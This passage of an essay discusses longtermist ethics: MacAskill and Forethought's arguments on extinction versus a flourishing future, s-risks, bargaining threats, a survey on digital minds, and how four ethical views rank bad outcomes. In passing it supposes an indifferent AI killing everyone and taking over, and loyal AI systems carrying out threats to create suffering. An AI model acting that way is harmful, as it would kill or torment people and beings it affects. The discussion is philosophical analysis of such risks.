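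A reply in *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against picturing a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value as barren, since the present world with all its harm and pain removed might achieve no more of that value.

### Is extinction easier to prevent?

MacAskill thinks the best objection to his argument is that nobody knows how to improve the far future. A project that raised Flourishing from 10% to 10.25% would match one that removed a tenth of the risk of catastrophe. That increase is small, but it would be hard to tell whether a project had achieved it.

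Extinction is also permanent. In the 2025 debate, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen worried that the effects of better values or institutions could fade unless something locked them in. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction, because AI could enforce institutions indefinitely or keep rulers alive. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely as lock-in.

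Forethought lists some practical differences. A single country or foundation can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic or pay for alignment research, whereas rules on AI rights or the ownership of space need wide agreement, often between countries. People also want to stay alive, so they may spend far more on survival once they see the danger. Because hardly anyone is trying to prevent subtle moral mistakes thousands of years from now, each additional person who works on the problem is more valuable but will have few allies.

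Even well-meant changes could backfire. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a reply to the series, notes that a space treaty signed now might stop people from later using advanced AI to agree on a better one.

Extinction is easier to define than a wasted future, but how bad it would be is still uncertain. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation if humans alone died out. Mogensen doubts this because he thinks evolution rarely produces creatures that accumulate technology as humans do. If he is right, an engineered pandemic that spared every other animal could permanently end civilisation on Earth.

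The risk of catastrophe and the level of Flourishing may also be linked. In an example from Forethought, half of all possible worlds are well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and 19% Flourishing, and half are badly run, with a 38% risk and 1% Flourishing. Someone who prevents a catastrophe is 95% likely to be in a badly run world, so the future they save has an expected value of only 1.9%, compared with an average of 10% across all the worlds.

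A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that competition could reverse this. Competition makes AI more dangerous, but it has also driven much of human progress, and a world under one all-powerful government might be safer but flourish less. If the 38% risk went with 19% Flourishing and the 2% risk with 1%, the future saved would be worth about 18%. MacAskill answered that liberal societies did well in the past largely because they were good at science and economic growth, an advantage they will lose once AI makes every kind of society advanced. His answer is plausible for technology but less convincing for moral progress, because societies may still need rivals to show them that they are wrong.

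### Futures worse than extinction

Multiplying the probability of survival by the value of the future if we survive gives an argument for survival only if the average surviving future is better than nothing. Forethought assumes that it is. One objection in the reply to the series is that the model can't produce a negative future because its factors lie between 0 and 1, although a civilisation that spread suffering animals through space or abused conscious software might easily be worse than nothing.

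Researchers call the danger of suffering on an astronomical scale an "s-risk". David Althaus and Lukas Gloor have argued that the worst outcomes involve suffering on this scale, and Tobias Baumann's book *Avoiding the Worst* (2022) is about preventing them.

The amount of suffering that would make a future bad overall depends on how much weight suffering gets relative to happiness. MacAskill's draft estimate is that it deserves 4 to 10 times as much. Suppose a civilisation divides all its resources between creating happiness and creating equally intense suffering. At a weight of 4, the future is worse than extinction if more than 20% of the resources go to suffering. At a weight of 10, the threshold is about 9%.

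### Why threats could be worse than indifference

An AI that wants only paper clips has no reason to make anyone suffer once it is in control. It might kill everyone and leave a universe with nothing of value. But a power with rivals may have a reason to create suffering, because it can threaten them with whatever they would hate most.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* gives an example in which Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice has nothing against animals, but she can gain by threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob gives her some of his resources. The more Bob cares about animals, the better her threat works. If he gives in, he loses resources he would have used well. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer and nobody gains.

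Alice would rather not carry out a threat, because she would lose something too. But if she never carried one out, nobody would believe her next one. Suffering is most likely when bargaining fails, for instance because Alice has irreversibly committed to punishing a refusal and Bob to refusing. Jesse Clifton's research agenda deals with conflict between AI systems, which might be much better than people at making such commitments.

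A small share of failed bargains could do enormous damage. Suppose rival powers spend 99% of their resources on creating good lives and 1% on carrying out threats, and each 1% spent on good lives is worth 1 point.

| How bad 1% spent on threats is | Value of the whole future |
|---|---|
| 10 times as bad as 1% spent on good lives is good | 89 |
| 50 times as bad | 49 |
| 100 times as bad | −1 |

In the last row, 99% of the future is good, but the future as a whole is slightly worse than the empty one left by the paper-clip AI. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* similarly warns that if nobody prevents threats, the future could "end up worse than nothing".

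Alignment in the ordinary sense wouldn't solve this, since Alice's AI could be perfectly loyal to her and still carry out the threat on her orders. The danger comes from several powers with conflicting values and nobody to restrain them, so it is one of the best reasons to think unchecked competition could be worse than a takeover by a single indifferent AI.

But rivals can also trade. One group might want only a common-sense utopia in the Milky Way, while another wants to fill the other galaxies with as much happiness as possible. They could divide the universe and both get nearly everything they want. A dictator would have nobody to threaten, but many moral views would have no one to bargain for them. A legal system that allowed trade and forbade threats would be best, but Forethought isn't sure that every group would accept one or that it would last.

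It is hard to say how likely any of this is. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they haven't studied threats closely. There is also very little public writing on the subject, partly because researchers fear that spreading ideas about threats would encourage people to make them.

MacAskill suspects that work on making good futures better is generally more valuable than work on s-risks (risks of mass suffering), though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities for good much more often than they create something terrible. Preventing mass suffering also seems so difficult that many people who tried concluded they were "clueless" about what would help. That difficulty is a reason to work on something else, but it isn't evidence that such futures would be less bad or less likely.

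Whether a small probability of the worst future should dominate the comparison depends on how bad that future could be. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare three utilitarian views. On all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. They also describe two strategies. The cautious one has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. The last two rows give the expected value of each strategy if a near-best future is worth 1 and the dystopia is the worst feasible future.

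| | No limit on good or bad | Limits on both | Limit only on good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 |
| Cautious strategy | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Ambitious strategy | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999 |

On the third view, a one in 10,000 chance of the worst future would cancel a near-certainty of the best one. On the other two views, the worst future would have to be about as likely as the best one to do so. People who dismiss mass suffering as too unlikely to matter are therefore also making the moral assumption that the worst future isn't thousands of times as bad as the best one is good.

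### How many conscious machines, and how happy?

The largest populations in these futures would probably be software. MacAskill expects wild animals to make up a vanishingly small share of the total, because the sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and computers in space could use that energy. The risk of mass suffering therefore depends heavily on whether machines can be conscious and how they would be treated.

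Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about this in February and March 2025. They were mainly philosophers and other academics, AI researchers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds, which the survey defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. These were the median estimates:

| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
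| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| Someone will create one by 2050 | 50% |
| Someone will create one by 2100 | 65% |

The participants also considered what would follow if the first digital mind were a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median answer was that within five years digital minds could together have as much "welfare capacity" as a billion humans. Welfare capacity is how much well-being or suffering a being can have, so reaching that total wouldn't necessarily take a billion machines. One system with a thousand times a human's capacity would count as much as a thousand people, though most participants doubted that such systems would contribute much to the total in the first ten years.

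They disagreed about whether these minds would be happy, but overall they leaned slightly towards expecting the good to outweigh the bad. Some expected developers to design systems for well-being, or systems to modify themselves to feel better. Others expected developers to neglect welfare, users to mistreat the systems, and training to cause suffering.

A group of forecasters could lean slightly towards happiness and still give misery a 40% chance, so that lean would do little to reassure someone who fears the worst case. Participants also expected the public to greatly underestimate how much digital minds can feel. They expected companies to create most digital minds in the first decade, and companies in a race would have a reason to save money on welfare if their customers didn't believe these minds could feel. Some safety measures, such as monitoring and shutdowns, might also harm the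 systems they control.

Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably overrepresents people who take digital minds seriously. This affects the estimates of whether and when such minds will exist more directly than the estimates of whether they would be happy, on which even this group was divided.

### Four ethical views

The next table ranks four outcomes from 1 (worst) to 4 (least bad). The ranks depend on four assumptions: extinction kills everyone now alive, lives at subsistence level are barely worth living, most people under the dictatorship have lives worth living, and the victims of mass suffering are mostly machines built later. An asterisk marks a rank that could change if the facts were different.

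| Ethical view | Extinction | Subsistence economy | Permanent dictatorship | Mass suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism: add up everyone's well-being | 2 | 4* | 3* | 1 |
| Only people who exist now count | 1* | 3* | 2* | 4* |
| Reducing suffering comes first | 4* | 2* | 3* | 1 |
| Human self-government matters most | 1 (tied) | 4* | 1 (tied) | 3* |

For a totalist, Hanson's economy of copied minds could be the best of the four or worse than extinction, depending on whether its many lives are slightly better or slightly worse than not existing. A dictatorship would also be worse than extinction if most of its subjects were miserable.

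Moorhouse and MacAskill also describe "critical-level" views, which count a life as good only if its well-being is above some positive threshold. If the threshold were 2 and each of 400,000 copied workers had a well-being of 1, each life would count as −1 and the total would be −400,000, even if they were all glad to be alive. Totalists and people with a critical-level view could agree on the facts about the subsistence economy and still disagree about whether it was better than extinction.

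Someone who counts only people alive today would usually rank extinction as the worst outcome and mass suffering among future machines as the least bad. Mass suffering would be the worst if its victims included people alive today, and extinction would hardly matter if it happened after all of them had died. Hanson's economy and a dictatorship fall in between. Their order depends on who owns property and how repressive the dictator is, since people who owned nothing in Hanson's economy might be worse off than under a mild dictator.

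If reducing suffering is the priority, extinction looks least bad because it ends human suffering and prevents most of the suffering that might follow. But that depends on what survives, since wild animals would go on suffering if only humans died, and an AI that killed everyone might create minds that suffer. On this view, the subsistence economy ranks as worse than the dictatorship only because it would probably contain more people, and a brutal regime with a large population could easily be worse.

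Extinction and permanent dictatorship would both end self-government completely, so they are the worst outcomes for people who value it for its own sake. Some of these people would still prefer dictatorship because they also value human survival. Mass suffering is less bad by the standard of self-government, because a democracy could cause it by voting to treat conscious machines as property. How bad the subsistence economy is depends on who governs it and whether copied human minds count as human. If they do, and they hold free elections, they could be desperately poor and still govern themselves.
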